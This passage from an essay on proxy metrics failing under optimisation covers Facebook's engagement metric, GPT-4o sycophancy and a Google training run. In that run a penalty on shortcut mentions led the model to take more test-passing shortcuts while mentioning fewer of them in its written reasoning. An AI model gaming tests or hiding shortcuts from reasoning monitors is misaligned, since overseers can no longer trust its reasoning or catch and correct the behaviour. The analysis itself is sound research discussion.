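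Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had tried various versions of the metric before launch and had done significant research, according to a news report circulated by the newsletter Canal Meio. He gave no figure for how well the points tracked well-being. According to the same report, internal researchers were expressing doubts by April 2019, over a year after the launch.

The company did not quickly fix the metric after doubts about it arose. Data scientists on the content-quality team worked on several possible changes, and an April 2020 memo describes a briefing at which Zuckerberg heard some of them. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of the Journal article, he resisted some of the proposed fixes because he worried they would reduce engagement. By then, the company was judging proposals to protect the true objective partly by their effect on a proxy.

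Facebook disputed that its ranking was to blame for political division and said the change was meant to improve people's experience, as Fox Business reported in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The memos are good evidence about what the metric rewarded, since the employees who wrote them had access to the data and little to gain by criticizing the company's product. They are much weaker evidence about the metric's effect on political division, which had many other causes in those years.

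### A penalty that reached a model's written reasoning

In the Google case, the proxy was close to the behavior it measured, yet training still made the two diverge. Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use this text to catch shortcuts, such as code written to pass a particular test without solving the problem. A planned shortcut often appears in the reasoning, so these mentions are a convenient proxy for shortcuts.

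*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model, so it is evidence about a developer's real training process rather than a product.

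| | Over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | up 26% |
| Shortcut-related words in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

At the start, almost 89 percent of the shortcuts appeared in the model's reasoning. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the suspicious features, so that for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned there then fell only slightly, from 89 to 80, while the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Although shortcuts had become more common, someone who tracked only the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

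On this calculation, the word count fell much more than the number of shortcuts mentioned. The model may have written less about each shortcut, or it may have stopped discussing shortcuts it considered and rejected. At the end of the run, the reasoning still revealed about 64 percent of shortcuts, so it remained partly informative.

In a similar Google run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, although it comes from only two runs. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26 percent rise in suspicious features, because models often learn more shortcuts during training anyway.

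The proxy failed because the penalty changed the signal. Before the penalty, training gave the model no reason to hide a shortcut, so its mentions of shortcuts matched its use of them fairly closely. Once mentions reduced reward, the model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and not mentioning it preserved whatever reward the shortcut earned. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, in which someone acts on a measure without acting on the thing that made it informative. The failure did not require extreme selection, and the designers had not forgotten to value honest solutions, which were the purpose of the penalty.

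This is the only one of the three cases with a figure for how good the proxy was before optimization damaged it. The figure, 89 percent, is a detection rate, not a correlation, and Google calculated it afterwards from the same run. It leaves out false alarms, in which the model mentions a shortcut but doesn't take it. Even a developer who had measured it in advance could not have used it to predict the effect of a penalty, because training had not yet favored hiding shortcuts.

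Google uses the run to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A developer can still read the reasoning to look for shortcuts, but must train on some other signal.

### How the failures came to light

These cases are public because something went wrong and someone wrote about it. Companies seldom publish long accounts of proxies that worked, so these three failures can't be used to estimate how often proxies fail. OpenAI's second post mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after the model's launch, which gives a rough denominator for a failure rate. But the release process had no sycophancy test, so even the updates that stayed in place may have made the model somewhat more sycophantic without anyone noticing.

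OpenAI and Facebook's researchers also judged true value only after the damage appeared, and neither published a measure of true value that others could check. Hindsight probably makes the warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI's testers were right that the April model felt slightly off, but the company doesn't report how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out fine.
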